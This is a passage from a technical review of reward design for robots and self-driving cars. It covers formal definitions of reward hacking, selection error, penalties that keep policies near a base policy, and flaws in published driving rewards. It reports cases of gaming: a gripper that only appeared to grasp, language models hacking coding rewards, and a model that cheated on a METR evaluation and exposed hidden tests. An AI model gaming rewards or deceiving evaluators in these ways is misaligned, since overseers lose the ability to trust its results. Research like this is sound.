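$$\min_{s'} \sum_i (s'_i - s_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s'_1 \le s'_2 \le \dots \le s'_m$$

The solution replaces any run of scores that is out of order with its average. Suppose the preferences rank three grasps A, B and C from worst to best, but their scores are 2, 4 and 3. The method averages the last two to 3.5, then rounds half-points up, which gives 2, 4 and 4. If the preferences are right, the edited scores before rounding are at least as close to the true scores as the original scores were.

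This removes every reversal from the training data by construction, but a tie doesn't count as a reversal. In the example, the tied scores for B and C no longer contradict the preference for C, but they don't express it either. The trained model still contradicts itself on new videos, where its scores and preferences agreed on 71.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 64.8 per cent for the same four-billion-parameter model trained on unedited labels. Its overall benchmark score rose only from 77.1 to 78.0.

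On 1,000 test items, the rank correlation with human judgements was 0.42 for the model's scores and 0.55 for its comparisons. An earlier model, RoboReward, reached 0.38 and 0.49. This supports the decision to trust comparisons over scores, but 0.55 is far from close agreement. Wang, Zhan and colleagues warn that any systematic error in the preferences will carry over to the scores. About half of their labels, like Robometer's progress labels, concern how far a task has progressed, and the rest are judgements of answers to questions about the videos. Neither kind would help much to distinguish a skilful success from a clumsy one.

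### Rubrics for written answers

Written work poses the same problem, since a doctor can recognise good medical advice without having a formula for it. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a checklist for each question. A model judge decides which items an answer meets, and the weighted share of those items can serve as the reward:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

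Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets item $j$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric for chest pain gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last items earns 0.7.

A rubric is as easy to read as a reward program, and it can include items that no sensor measures, such as "is considerate". But the judge has to interpret such items, and the rubric's weights are as hard to justify as those in the hand-written driving reward. The rubric still omits any criterion that the expert cannot name.

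Model judges can come close to human agreement when the criterion is narrow. *$R^3$* (2026) trains robots to reason in words, and a model judge grades how well each response matches the intended meaning. On 100 responses, three model judges gave the same grade as the majority of three people 90, 91 and 93 times. Individual people matched the majority 94.7 times on average, though each person's own grade counted towards that majority. The judge used in training differed from the majority only in choosing between the grades 0 and 0.25, where people were also unsure. Its one clear failure was occasionally confusing "red pentagon" with "red moon".

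## When the reward and the intention come apart

A *proxy reward* is the reward that training actually optimises. Researchers call the standard people have in mind the *true reward*. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that increases the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The winning driving reward from REvolve gives full reward to a car that weaves at the target speed, yet the policy trained on it drove well. A useful definition of reward hacking therefore has to distinguish a reward that some policy could exploit from a policy that exploits it.

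### Rewards that disagree about a pair of policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the first of these. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies $\Pi$ if it contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

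Let $J_1$ be the true return and $J_2$ the proxy return. Switching from policy $\pi'$ to policy $\pi$ can raise $J_2$ while lowering $J_1$. If this is not true of any pair of policies, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, any choice of rooms that this proxy ranks above another is at least as good for her, so the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair. The pair becomes hackable if she rewards only the attic, because cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although their true scores are 1 and 2.

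The first proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If its policy can involve chance, it might clean only the attic, and only on half of all days, scoring 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so this proxy is hackable too.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Suppose $\Pi$ contains an *open set*, which roughly means a policy together with every policy that differs slightly from it in its action probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on $\Pi$, and neither gives all policies the same return, then for all $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in $\Pi$

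$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \iff J_2(\pi) < J_2(\pi')$$

An unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. A policy's return is a weighted sum, $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$, where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, so each reward has one direction of steepest increase in the space of these visit counts. If two rewards have different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

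Considering only policies that score nearly the best possible proxy return doesn't make an imperfect proxy unhackable, because that set also contains an open set. With a finite set of policies, some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists, provided the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line, a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original statement. The paper also recovers the main theorem as a special case of a wider result.

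Almost any driving reward that a person or a language model writes is hackable in this sense, but that doesn't establish how much harm to expect. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if training would never reach either policy or the two differ only slightly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly objects that knowing a pair is hackable does not settle whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful.

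### A correlation that breaks under training

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the reason designers choose a proxy, which is that it matches what they want for behaviour they can imagine. They represent that behaviour by a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. A proxy $\tilde R$ is *$r$-correlated* with the true reward $R$ if, over the states and actions of the base policy,

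$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0$$

In this formula, $J$ is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for $\tilde R$ has a lower true return than the base policy, $J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$. A reward unrelated to the goal doesn't count as a proxy, and a mediocre result isn't reward hacking if it is at least as good as the base policy's.

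*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studies a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share a motorway with simulated human drivers. The aim is to keep commutes short. Average speed is a sensible proxy, because in ordinary traffic faster cars mean shorter commutes. But a policy trained to maximise average speed stops the automated cars on the slip road. This raises the average because motorway traffic no longer has to slow down for merging cars, but everyone on the slip road is stuck. Human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely, so the correlation between speed and short commutes in ordinary traffic didn't reveal the problem.

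The correlation also depends on whose behaviour supplies the data. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between speed and short commutes under a model of human driving, but Pan and colleagues measured a negative one for the same substitution over whole runs of their own trained policies.

### Where the gap comes from

Rewards and intentions come apart for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

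A reward can omit a criterion. Pan and colleagues used a policy to set the level of social restrictions in a simulated pandemic. The true reward covered health, the economy and political damage, but the proxy left out political damage. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before there were visible signs of infection. This kept hospital use and average restrictions low, but caused political damage that the proxy didn't measure. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measured qualities must put too little effort into the ones left out.

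A reward function can also include the right criteria but give them the wrong weights. In the Atari game Riverraid, where the player flies a plane along a river, the true reward was for staying alive while moving smoothly, and the proxy gave smoothness too little weight. Both rewards rose early in training, but further training on the proxy lowered the true reward.

Average speed is a measurable stand-in that can fail even when it covers every car on the road. Speed measured only on the motorway is a worse one, because congestion can move to streets without sensors. Causal confusion, as in the example of the spoon behind the patient's head, produces a stand-in that no designer chose.

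The reward may also match the judges' assessments but miss a fault that they cannot see, as happened with a robot gripper described below. Finally, when scores are noisy, a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate favours candidates that scored well by luck. This can happen even when the criteria have no flaws.

### More capable agents and sudden changes

Pan and colleagues tested whether better learners make these problems worse. They built nine flawed proxies in four environments, trained policies on each, and varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In the fourth environment, the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

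| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
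| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Small networks let the automated car merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car instead, and the true reward dropped sharply while the proxy reward jumped. Pan and colleagues call this kind of shift a *phase transition*. A designer who had tested only small networks would have had little reason to expect it.

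Tests of other kinds of capability gave weaker results. Finer control of the car's acceleration lowered the true reward, and more virus testing, which gave the pandemic policy better information, lowered it slightly. The proxy reward, which the agent was supposed to be exploiting, stayed roughly the same in both cases.

One flawed proxy did no harm. It rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving with as little shooting as possible, and larger networks trained on it flew better and earned more of the game's own points by passing checkpoints. Even so, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely.

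In the diabetes task, which policy counts as reward hacking depends on which reward the researchers choose as the true one. Pan and colleagues took the side of a poor patient, for whom the true reward is low cost and the proxy is low health risk. Using prices of \$1,350 for an emergency visit and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin, they found the larger network's treatment safer but more expensive. Laidlaw and colleagues instead made health the true reward and the cost of insulin the proxy. A doctor and a patient could disagree in the same way about which policy is hacking.

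Later work confirms the basic finding and revises the claim about capability. Laidlaw and colleagues again saw the true reward collapse in the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators. Language models have also shown sudden onsets of hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size in one coding environment. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) suggests a mechanism. Models that had been solving problems honestly returned to hacking when honest solutions earned too little reward, and they did so sooner when the researchers capped the number of correct solutions that counted in each training step. Easier problems kept one model honest throughout but did not stop another from returning to hacking. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), for most of the models and games tested, hacking became more common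 as tasks got harder, which fits this account.

In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, stronger models tended to hack less, though even the strongest did so to some extent. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same trend. With its better reward design, the hacking rate fell from 25.5 per cent for a model with 2 billion parameters to 11.9 per cent for one with 32 billion. With a poorer design, the reward favoured worse behaviour at every size.

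These results are compatible with Pan's if the effect of skill depends on whether good behaviour can earn the top proxy score. A strong programmer can pass the visible tests by writing a correct program, so skill reduces the need to cheat. But even perfect merging can't raise the average speed as much as blocking the slip road, so a more skilled driver is more likely to block it. The newer evidence comes from language models, and nobody has shown that it carries over to robots.

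### Picking the best of 112

REvolve's driving search produced 112 policies. Suppose a designer picks the one with the highest score, and each score is $x = q + e$, where $q$ is the policy's true quality and $e$ is judging error. Assume that the qualities and errors are all independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The scores then have variance $1 + 1 = 2$ and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 112 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.55, so the winner's score averages $1.41 \times 2.55 \approx 3.6$. The best estimate of a policy's quality, given its score, is

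$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid x] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,x = \frac{x}{2}$$

The winner is therefore about 1.8 better than the average policy, and the other 1.8 of its lead is error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the general formula, in which error makes up the same share of the lead as it does of the variance.

With about 25 comparisons per policy, each Elo rating was uncertain by 135 points either way, a standard deviation of about 69. If the policies' true ratings had the same standard deviation, the top-rated policy would appear to lead the average by about 250 points, and about 125 of those points would reflect a real difference.

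Fresh evaluators correct this estimate. Their errors are independent of the luck that put the policy on top, so their scores for it would average 1.8. But the truly best of the 112 policies averages 2.55, so the designer has still lost about 0.75, and measuring the winner again won't recover it. *Valuing Winners* (2026) draws this distinction for randomised experiments, between overestimating the chosen treatment and the loss from not choosing the best one. Hazra and colleagues' new evaluators addressed only the overestimate, since they judged policies that the search had already selected.

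Choosing a better policy requires collecting more judgements first. With four times as many comparisons per policy, the error variance falls to a quarter and the average quality of the winning policy rises from 1.8 to about 2.3. Retesting only the top ten policies and choosing again using all the scores takes fewer comparisons.

Some of these assumptions make the designer's problem look easier than it is, and others make it look harder. Policies in an evolutionary search descend from one another, so their qualities are not independent. A few disastrous policies would also give the distribution of quality a longer tail than a normal distribution has. Shared errors matter most. If all the evaluators mistake fast driving for skilful driving, a new panel of similar people will repeat the mistake. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which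 a faulty model makes the chosen option look good even when analysts evaluate it on separate data.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on questions never used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Larger sets led to bigger real improvements on one task but not on another. The normal model also somewhat overestimated the scores' reliability when a few rewrites were disastrous.

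### A grasp that was not a grasp

OpenAI used the method that taught Hopper its backflip to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. People chose between short clips of its attempts. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object.

The learned reward accurately captured what people chose, but their judgements were mistaken. Human judgement is itself a proxy whenever the view is partial. If $o(\theta)$ is what the camera shows of a rollout $\theta$, people give the rollout a score $F(o(\theta))$, and two rollouts that look alike get the same score whatever the gripper is doing. Hovering in front of an object is much easier than grasping it, so training is likely to produce hovering first.

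The same thing can happen to a sensor. In a small grid world that Laidlaw and colleagues borrowed from Leike and colleagues, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which every plant appears watered. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) formalises the problem for human feedback. It defines *deceptive inflation*, where a policy does well because people overestimate its performance, and *overjustification*, where a policy sacrifices real performance to make its good behaviour easier to see. A driving policy would show overjustification if it slowed down at every empty junction because evaluators like visible caution.

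### What can be done, and how well it works

OpenAI fixed the gripper by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. More camera angles should also help people judge depth, and ROOT films each policy from several. But the gripper is only one example of such a fix, and ROOT's experiments did not isolate the effect of the extra angles.

Longer rollouts give consequences time to appear. A ten-second clip of the motorway might show a waiting car and smoothly flowing traffic, and only a longer one would show that the car never merges. This argument holds for faults that emerge with time, but it rests on examples like this one rather than on trials of different clip lengths. Doubling the length of each clip doubles the viewing time, so the same evaluators can make only half as many comparisons in the time they have, and the selection error grows.

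Checks on the simulator's state don't rely on the camera. A program can test whether the object rises with the gripper, and a hovering gripper would fail that test. In ROOT, gait measurements showed that a trotting policy had failed the task, although the panel of models had rated it highly. *SpecBench* offers stronger evidence from programming. Weak and strong models both scored almost full marks on the visible tests, and only hidden tests showed which models' programs worked. The hidden tests were informative because nobody had optimised against them. Once a check is used in the reward or for selection, it becomes part of the proxy being optimised.

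A model can expose parts of a test even when the test is hidden. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, and in one case it submitted code that revealed parts of the hidden test suite. The estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure (95 per cent interval 5 to 40), 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating (13 to 11,400), and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. The estimate varies about 24-fold depending on how cheating is scored, even though software tasks are much easier to check than a graceful walk.

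Pan and colleagues tried a check that compares a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy and flags large differences, which requires no definition of success. They tested three such detectors in detail on five tasks. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Scores ranged from 45 to 89 per cent, and every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task.

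Reading a reward function's code can reveal faults before training, such as the cap that cancels the steering term in REvolve's winning reward, or a penalty with the wrong sign. These examples show that a careful reader can find such faults, but not how often readers do. Both faults are also in the formula itself, whereas others depend on what a policy can do in a particular environment. Someone could read "average speed of all vehicles" many times without thinking that a policy might block a slip road. Inverse reward design addresses some of these unforeseen cases by keeping the robot uncertain about them.

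The remaining approach is to limit optimisation. Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting either the set of policies or the search through it. The simplest way is to stop early. In the experiments of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a cautious stopping rule always prevented the true reward from falling, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

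Laidlaw and colleagues instead keep the policy near the base policy. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the share of time, with later steps discounted, that a policy spends on each combination of state and action. They measure how far it has moved by

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

Let $\Delta$ be the policy's gain over the base policy in true return, divided by $\sigma_R$, and let $\tilde\Delta$ be its gain in proxy return, divided by $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. For any policy that stays within the states and actions the base policy covers, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

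$$\Delta \ge \frac{\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

If the proxy improves by more than the square-root term, the true reward must have improved too. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and cars under the base policy spend 1 per cent of their time standing on the slip road. If a new policy raises this to 2 per cent and otherwise divides its time as before, the true reward is guaranteed to improve once the proxy improves by more than 0.06 standard deviations. If the new policy raises it to 50 per cent, the same guarantee requires a proxy improvement of almost 3 standard deviations.

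Chatbot training usually uses an action penalty instead, which penalises changes in the probability of each action. This can miss reward hacking in longer tasks, because small changes add up. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each dose takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, where higher is better. The occupancy penalty is based on $\chi^2$.

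| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty prevented hacking in all four tasks. In the traffic and diabetes tasks, it achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it achieved only 11 per cent. With a language model, where the two kinds of penalty are the same, replacing the usual formula with $\chi^2$ raised the score only from 16.81 to 16.94. The researchers set the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a real designer cannot do.

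Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out this weakness. (They are not the group behind MLREF.) They train the policy against the worst reward that still has correlation $r$ with the proxy:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{R} \; J(\pi, R)$$

Liu and colleagues' policies did better than Laidlaw's under such worst-case rewards and remained competitive on the true one. Liu and colleagues also found that Laidlaw's policies still reached states that the base policy had not visited, because the network that estimates $\mu_\pi / \mu_{\text{base}}$ had not been trained enough. Their lower bound on the true improvement is tighter than Laidlaw's, but a little algebra shows that both become positive at exactly the same point, so the tighter bound certifies no additional policies as safe. Someone still has to choose $r$, and they know of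 no principled way to do so.

One version of the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It outputs the weights under which the trained policy would do worst, so a designer can see which criteria the policy is most likely to sacrifice. The method's advantage shrank when the true reward contained features missing from training, so it offers less protection for criteria that nobody has named.

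All these penalties require a base policy that already behaves acceptably. For driving, recordings of careful drivers could provide one, and staying close to it loses little if people want the car to drive much as those drivers do. OpenAI's researchers had no base policy that could do an acceptable backflip when they set out to teach Hopper one.

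## Evidence from driving

### What passengers want

Keeping a car's behaviour close to that of human drivers makes sense only if people want to be driven the way people drive. Basu and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption with a driving simulator in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* Participants drove in the simulator and later rode in an automated car that drove in several styles, including their own. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, though they also tended to believe that the style they preferred was theirs. Their preferences also depended on the traffic situation.

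If a designer had asked these people how the car should drive, they might have said "drive like me", and a car that did so would have disappointed them. Recordings of their driving would have misled the designer in the same way. Their choices between rides were better evidence of what they wanted, which supports using comparisons for driving. The result also complicates using human drivers as a standard. Hazra and colleagues treat an expert human's driving as the upper limit of performance, but passengers who like a defensive style could rate a car above the expert.

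*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* lists what a driving reward should account for, including progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience and effects on people outside the car. The judgements of pedestrians, cyclists, residents, manufacturers and regulators matter as well as those of passengers, because they all have a stake in these factors. The weight of each factor can differ between regions or even between two trips in the same car. An evaluator watching a short video can judge smoothness or lane-keeping, but she cannot see fuel use and learns little about how the car looked to a cyclist.

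### Flaws in published driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes eight checks for finding errors in rewards before training. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of its results |
| 2. Order of preference | It ranks two drives the opposite way from nearly everyone |
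| 3. Risk tolerance | It accepts more crashes than people would |
| 4. Loopholes | It encourages bad behaviour that trained policies show |
| 5. Missing attributes | It ignores an outcome that people care about |
| 6. Redundant attributes | It counts the same outcome twice |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer tuned it to improve the agent's performance |
| 8. Incomplete description | The publication omits details such as the discount rate or when a drive ends |

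The researchers applied these checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten in detail and corresponded with the authors for most of those. Most of the reward functions, and often all of them, failed tests from the first three checks. Thirteen of the 19 publications used shaping, and two more arguably did. They rewarded cars for keeping near the centre of the lane, steering straight at all times, passing other vehicles or staying in the same lane. Each behaviour is usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

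The researchers generally advise specifying how to measure outcomes and leaving the agent to work out how to achieve them. This advice is harder to apply to tacit judgements, which are often about the manner of driving. Passenger experience is one of the listed outcomes, so a smoothness term is part of the goal if the designer included it because passengers dislike weaving. If she included it only to prevent crashes, it is a risky hint about how to drive safely. Readers of the code can't tell which reason she had, so she needs to record the purpose of each term separately.

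REvolve also has the problem covered by the seventh check, because it revises rewards according to how the trained policies behave. The 2021 article describes the usual practice as judging trained policies subjectively, with no agreed procedure. REvolve provides a procedure and several judges, but its assessment of every candidate reward still depends on one learning algorithm.

### Putting a price on a crash

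The third check uses an *indifference point*, a mixture of outcomes that scores the same as some alternative. Suppose a reward function gives one point per metre driven and subtracts 500 for a collision, and a parked car earns nothing. A car that crashes every 500 metres also averages zero, so driving scores higher than staying parked if crashes are any less frequent than that. At 10 metres per second, that is one crash every 50 seconds. To move the indifference point to one crash per 100,000 kilometres, the designer would have to raise the penalty to 100 million points.

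Nearly everyone prefers a drive without a crash, so people's comparisons of driving clips show that the crash penalty should be large, but not whether it should be 500 points or 100 million. Evaluators also can't see the difference between two low crash rates, because a car travelling at 10 metres per second takes about 2,800 hours to cover 100,000 kilometres. A designer therefore has to set the acceptable risk from other evidence, such as accident records, and use people's judgements for the qualities that show up in an ordinary drive.

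### How people rated REvolve's drivers

Hazra and colleagues trained their cars in a simulated neighbourhood with parked cars, moving cars and animals. After the searches ended, new evaluators compared videos of the human expert and the best policy from each method. The last column below gives REvolve's expected score against each rival, calculated from the Elo gaps and counting a tie as half a win.

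| Driver | Elo rating | Expected score of REvolve against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 1586 | 48% |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | – |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 57% |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 61% |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 72% |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 74% |

The 11-point gap between the human expert and REvolve means an expected 52 to 48 split in their comparisons. With a 178-point gap, REvolve should beat the expert-written reward in about three comparisons out of four. These ratings fluctuate by about 50 points, so only the 178-point gap is good evidence of a difference.

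The ratings also depend on how many comparisons each driver took part in, because every driver starts at 1500. A driver who wins six comparisons in a row against opponents rated 1500 reaches 1586, the same rating as a driver who wins about 62 per cent of a very long series against such opponents. If the ratings had not settled, the gaps in the table could understate the real differences.

REvolve and Eureka each ran with both automatic and human feedback, so the effects of feedback and search method can be roughly separated. Replacing automatic feedback with human feedback raised the rating by 46 points for REvolve and 88 for Eureka. Replacing Eureka's search with REvolve's raised it by 118 points with automatic feedback and 76 with human feedback. For driving, the search method seems to have mattered at least as much as human feedback, though two random seeds are too few to be sure.

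The driving experiments also tested REvolve's two ways of making new programs, crossover and mutation. Crossover alone gave better results than mutation alone, and using both gave the best. This suggests that combining good terms from different programs helps more than editing one term at a time. Gains had levelled off by the fifth of the seven generations. Stopping there would have saved 400 human judgements and 1,600 processor-hours.

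### New roads and heavier traffic

A reward that works in one neighbourhood may rely on that neighbourhood's features. To test this, Hazra and colleagues used the best rewards to train new policies in two other simulated environments. The first had marked lanes and a different landscape but similar traffic. The second had more traffic, with several cars actively manoeuvring. The last column shows the scores recalculated with every undriven step counted as zero.

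| Environment | Driver | Fitness | Steps driven | Fitness with undriven steps as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New landscape (1,500 steps) | Human expert | 0.95 | 1,500 | 0.95 |
| | REvolve | 0.86 | 1,146 | 0.66 |
| | Eureka | 0.73 | 759 | 0.37 |
| | Expert-written reward | 0.71 | 710 | 0.34 |
| Heavier traffic (1,000 steps) | Human expert | 0.75 | 1,000 | 0.75 |
| | REvolve | 0.68 | 135 | 0.09 |
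| | Eureka | 0.57 | 99 | 0.06 |
| | Expert-written reward | 0.48 | 71 | 0.03 |

REvolve's reward led to longer drives than the other two rewards in both environments, so it carried over at least in part. But the results varied a lot. In the new landscape, REvolve's drives averaged 1,146 steps (standard deviation 297) and Eureka's averaged 759 (standard deviation 167).

In heavier traffic, REvolve's car completed less than a seventh of the drive, but its fitness was only 0.07 below that of a human who completed all of it. This is possible because the fitness formula scores speed and position at each moment and gives −1 for a collision, but has no term for the number of steps driven. If the result is an average over the steps driven, one −1 among 135 steps lowers it by little more than 0.01. Under the same assumption, a car that drove perfectly for 49 steps and crashed on the 50th would score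 0.96, compared with the human's 0.75.

The formula probably also penalised the human for sensibly slowing down around other cars. It gives full marks for speed only between 8 and 11.5 metres per second, so a car exactly on its path at 6 metres per second scores just 0.71.

GPT-4's instructions, by contrast, defined success as 1,000 consecutive steps without a crash. Hazra and colleagues also wrote a stricter formula for their running humanoid, giving it a score of zero if it falls before the end. The driving formula determined both the winner of REvolve Auto's search and the weights of the expert-written reward, so either could gain fitness without the car learning to survive longer. The human-guided search avoided this problem to the extent that its evaluators saw crashes in the videos and voted against them.

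The reward only partly explains the short drives. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the policy's vision sometimes fails to detect oncoming cars. The policy also has no brake and can slow down only by releasing the throttle, since its 66 actions are 33 steering angles, each with the throttle on or off. This also limits what the study can show about tacit judgement, because no reward could have trained these cars to brake gently.

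### When crashing pays better than waiting

REvolve's winning reward also fails to distinguish a collision from driving too slowly. It sets penalties of −100 and −10 respectively, but the limit that cancels its steering term turns both into −1. The instructions given to GPT-4 help to explain this. One recommended a fixed range such as −1 to 1, and another, in the crossover prompt, required penalties for collisions and inactivity to take precedence over the other terms.

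A collision still costs more than one slow step, because it ends the drive and the car loses all later rewards. With the discount rate of 0.99 used in training, a car that earned 1 at every step for ever would have a return of 100. Suppose instead that traffic forces the car to wait for $k$ steps, at −1 each, after which it earns 1 per step. Its return is

$$100\,(2 \times 0.99^k - 1)$$

With a wait of 30 steps, the return is about 48, far higher than the −1 for crashing at once. With a wait of 70 steps, it is about −1.03, slightly lower than the return for crashing at once. Nearly everyone would rather wait than crash, so the reward fails the second of the eight checks.

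The same reward also tolerates a lot of risk in moving traffic. Consider a car that always drives safely at 8 metres per second, half a metre off centre, with steady steering. It earns about 0.745 per step, a return of 74.5. A second car drives at the target speed and earns 1 per step, but has a chance $p$ of crashing at each step. Its return is

$$V = \frac{1 - 2p}{1 - 0.99\,(1 - p)}$$

The two returns are equal when $p$ is about 0.0034, or one crash every 300 steps. A car with that crash rate would complete a 1,000-step drive about once in 30 attempts. If it crashed slightly less often, it would get a higher return than the car that always finishes.

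These calculations describe the best policy under the printed program. They don't show that the trained car made either choice, and it may never have had to wait 70 steps. A designer who used the program in a city with long red lights would have more reason to worry.

Adding 1 to every reward and halving the result fixes the first problem, because crashing and waiting are then both worth 0 and good driving is worth 1. A car that waits and later drives on then always does better than one that crashes. The Farama Foundation forbids negative rewards in the widely used highway simulator it maintains, because an agent may cause a collision to end the episode and avoid further losses. The foundation also assumes in its documentation that adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy. This is true for drives of fixed length, but not for drives that a crash can cut short.

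The remedy does not fix the tolerance of risk at the target speed. Removing the limit of −1 would help, because a crash would then subtract 100 points in addition to the lost rewards. However, short videos are not enough to determine how large the penalty should be.

### Highway driving without human judges

In *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could improve on the highway simulator's official reward. Their search worked much like Eureka's. After each round, the model received a report of driving results such as the collision rate. They began with GPT-4 but switched to Claude 3 Haiku, which was cheaper and wrote better rewards.

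The first generated rewards did worse than the official one, but those generated after five rounds did better. Han and colleagues tested the policies in 100 scenarios for each of three traffic settings, from three lanes with light traffic to four lanes with dense traffic. On average, the success rate with the generated rewards was 22 per cent higher than with the official reward. The simulator's developers had tuned the training settings to suit the official reward, which makes the result more impressive.

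Success here means only that the car avoided collisions for 40 decision steps. The official reward also increases with speed, so the test measured only part of it. A generated reward could raise the success rate by making the car drive more cautiously. One printed version of the program adds collision, speed and lane terms with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A car that hasn't crashed then gets at least 0.6 per step, however slowly it drives. Average speeds alongside the success rates would show whether the cars drove better or only more cautiously.

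The task description covered comfort as well as safety, but no passenger judged the ride and the success measure does not include comfort. The study therefore shows that a language model can improve a driving reward when the aim is easy to measure, as Eureka did for robots. Hazra and colleagues provide more direct evidence on tacit judgement because people chose between the drives. Both studies used only simulators. Hazra and colleagues call real-world use a key open question, and suggest training a policy in simulation on a REvolve reward before transferring it to a real car.

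## Evidence from locomotion and dexterous manipulation

Forward speed is an obvious measure of how well a robot runs, and the angle of a door is an obvious measure of how well a robot hand opens it. Neither measures how the movement looks, so experiments on these tasks can compare the behaviour people prefer with the behaviour that scores highest on a simple formula.

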